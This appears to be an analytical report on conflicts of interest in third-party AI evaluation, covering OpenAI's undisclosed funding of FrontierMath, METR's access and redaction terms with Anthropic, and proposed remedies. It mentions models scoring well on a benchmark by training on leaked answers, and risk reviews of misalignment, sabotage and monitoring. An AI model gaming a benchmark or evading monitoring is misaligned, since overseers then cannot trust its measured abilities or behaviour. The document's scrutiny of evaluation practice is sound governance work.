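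In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic adopts the principle that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It named METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Accenture had announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help large businesses adopt its models. A consultancy of Accenture's size does not depend on one partner, but it has a commercial reason to want Anthropic to do well, which METR lacks.

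### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

The clearest known case of a hidden payment concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI announced in November 2024. The problems had to stay secret because a model trained on the answers can score well without being able to do the mathematics.

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems in Epoch AI's benchmark, compared with at most 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed the same day that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Fortune (2025) reported that a contractor's complaint led Tamay Besiroglu, an associate director at Epoch AI, to apologise. He said that OpenAI's contract had prevented an earlier disclosure.

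In the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the contractor complained mainly on behalf of the mathematicians who had written the problems. The Decoder reported that there were more than 60 of them. They had promised to keep the problems secret, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use them. But OpenAI had access to much of the set, though Epoch AI withheld the solutions to some problems as a check. The two organisations had agreed verbally that OpenAI would not train on the material, and an OpenAI researcher said that the company had not used it to guide the development of o3.

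None of this shows that OpenAI's score was false. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and published a lower score, about 10%. The difference had innocent explanations, since OpenAI had probably used more computing power and the two tests covered different versions of the problem set. But an organisation that was simply serving its funder would be unlikely to publish a lower score.

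The harm came from the secrecy. For six weeks, mathematicians and journalists thought the benchmark was independent, and some contributors might have refused to take part if they had known that OpenAI was paying for it. Epoch AI had a duty to tell contributors before they started work, and it should not have signed a contract that prevented this. OpenAI shares the blame because it benefited from the silence and could have ended it at any time.

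In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI admitted that its December announcement had still not explained who owned the problems and who could see them. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they took part. The financial relationship continued, and Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned a harder set of problems.

### Who can edit or delay a report

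An evaluator who takes no money may still need the developer's permission to publish, as under OpenAI's contract terms. METR's agreements have varied considerably, and METR usually describes them, so readers can compare what the agreements allowed the companies to do with what the companies did.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on both the full and the redacted drafts of Anthropic's report. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies let METR test their internal models. The companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared, but METR says they had no editorial control. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026) adds that a company could have left the exercise without any public announcement.

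The terms changed again in October 2026, when Anthropic gave METR staff access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six evaluators would work at Anthropic and that the company could not veto their conclusions. Anthropic could still require them to remove some sensitive material, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

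| METR's work | What the developer could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Redact its own report | Both sides revised their drafts, and METR judged the redactions justified on balance |
| Study of four companies, spring 2026 | Approve which non-public evidence appeared, or leave quietly | METR noted in the text where missing evidence was important to its conclusions |
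| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any of it | No redactions, and minor changes after Anthropic's comments |
| Assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative |

Anthropic left the October review alone when it could have blocked it, but removed most of the key evidence from the November assessment, even though it had less power over that one. This is probably because METR saw more confidential information for the November assessment, and so had more that it could not publish. METR wrote the October review from a single document, while for the November assessment its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data.

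Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but a company could also cite it to hide something embarrassing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) partly compensates for the redactions by listing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Readers can see where the gaps are but cannot judge whether the missing evidence supports the conclusion.

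### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its wishes. It reasoned that the models probably lacked strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment was unlikely to have escaped notice, and that monitoring would probably catch much of what remained.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and placed much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident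 that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

If the models are safe because they are not yet capable enough to do great harm, that reason for reassurance will disappear as they improve. Good monitoring might keep them safe for longer.

Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. After seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders did not know what the examples were, so they could not check this judgment and had to decide how far to trust METR.

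One way to look for bias is to ask which conclusions suited Anthropic. Bias in its favour cannot easily explain the finding that the hidden evidence made its monitoring look worse, because Anthropic had no reason to want anyone to say that. Bias could more easily explain METR's agreement that overall risk was low, which was the answer Anthropic wanted and which readers could not fully test. METR may well have been right, but a slightly too friendly evaluator might also criticise the reasoning sharply and still agree with the result.

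METR's other reviews fit both interpretations. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but added that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The last point was an uncomfortable one to raise with Anthropic, which was sharing its office with METR.

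Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions, so the veto right had no visible effect on that review. But readers see only the reports that a company allows, and they could not tell from the frankness of those reports whether the company had blocked others.

### Whether evaluation mainly serves the companies

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, and that the two organisations are too close. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts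 some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and says the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

METR's defenders can reply that nobody else could do the work. Only people who know the current research can understand how a developer trains and monitors its models, and most of them know one another. Unless a law compels access, the developer has to agree to it. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* lists companies' willingness and government mandates among the things that will determine how much auditing METR can do. If METR had refused to work on these terms, the public would not have the criticisms it has published and would have gained nothing in return.

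Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority. Anthropic could end METR's access, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor after a bad report. The charge that METR is useless as a check goes too far, since a company that wanted a compliant evaluator would not have chosen one that called its evidence "far from adequate". Legal authority would not remove the social ties, either. In 2009 a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that the Reserve Bank's staff had become too deferential to the banks they supervised.

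Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should earn trust by publishing their evidence. If they only announce a verdict, she says, nobody can tell a careful investigation from a careless one. Explaining what they saw and how they analysed it would let other scientists reach their own view, and a developer would gain less by hiring a friendly evaluator. Her proposal is attractive because nobody has to prove that evaluators are unbiased. Its obvious limit, which she accepts, is that companies will keep some evidence secret. Six weeks after she published the paper, Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

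### Remedies

| Remedy | What it could fix | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Readers' ignorance of a tester's interests | Leaves the interests in place |
| Recusal | Friendships, shares and job offers | Few experts may remain |
| Pooled funding | Dependence on one client's money | The developer may still choose the evaluator |
| Assignment by a regulator | Developers choosing friendly evaluators | Needs a law and enough qualified evaluators |
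| Publication rights | Suppressed or delayed findings | Some secrets are dangerous to publish |
| Back-checks | Careless or dishonest results | Doubles the work and needs the same access |

Disclosure takes little effort, and the FrontierMath case shows how much damage its absence can do. But disclosure alone may not make anyone more accurate. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it close up. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers did not discount the advice enough.

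Recusal removes a tester's conflict of interest from the evaluation. A tester who has applied for a job at a developer should not judge that developer's model, and she can withdraw without waiting for a rule change. Recusal is harder when the field is small. If a team of six excluded everyone with a close friend at the company, it might have two people left.

Pooled funding and assignment by a regulator are the nearest equivalents to the Gujarat reforms. Each developer could pay a levy into a common fund, and a public body could choose evaluators from a list of people who had passed security checks. A developer that disliked a report could not then cut the evaluator's income or replace them. The EU's code of practice asks companies to bring in independent evaluators but lets the companies find them. Random assignment would be less effective than it was in Gujarat because only a handful of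 organisations are capable of the work, and an evaluator might be assigned a kind of model they knew little about.

Publication rights would do the most for an evaluator like METR, which already refuses developers' money. A reasonable rule would give the developer a fixed number of days to remove details that could help attackers or competitors, while the evaluator kept the right to state its conclusion and say what was missing. METR's November terms came close to this. Evaluators could also register each assessment publicly when it starts, as medical researchers register trials before they know the results so that others can notice when one goes unpublished. There would then be a public record of the assessment even after a vetoed report or a quiet withdrawal.

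Individual testers can disclose their interests, step aside when they have close ties to the developer, and refuse to sign a report if edits have made it misleading, though they can't create a central fund or a register. An ordinary user who reviews a chatbot has much lighter duties, because readers don't treat the review as an official safety assessment. But a user who owns shares in the developer, or whom the developer paid for the review, has the same duty to disclose this as a professional tester.

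### An experiment with AI evaluators

Researchers could repeat the forensic experiment with AI evaluators. They would give all the evaluators the same test logs and tell each one, at random, that the developer, a regulator or a competitor had commissioned the review. Some questions would have clear right answers, such as whether a model had completed a coding task. Others would call for judgement, such as whether its reasoning suggested deception and whether the developer's safeguards were adequate.

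With about 64 people in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between any two groups. Finding nearly 200 qualified evaluators would be difficult, though some could be graduate students in machine learning. Participants would have to agree beforehand that the study might mislead them, and would have to be told the truth afterwards.

Such an experiment could not measure the effect of a real contract or a real friendship. To measure those effects, a regulator could commission a second assessment of one in five models, chosen at random after the first evaluator had finished. The second team would have the same access, no previous dealings with the developer and public funding. If second teams regularly found more danger than the evaluators chosen by developers, there would be a strong case for no longer letting developers choose.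 If the two agreed even on questions of judgement, the problem would be small, and the money needed for pooled funding and assignment would be better spent on longer tests.
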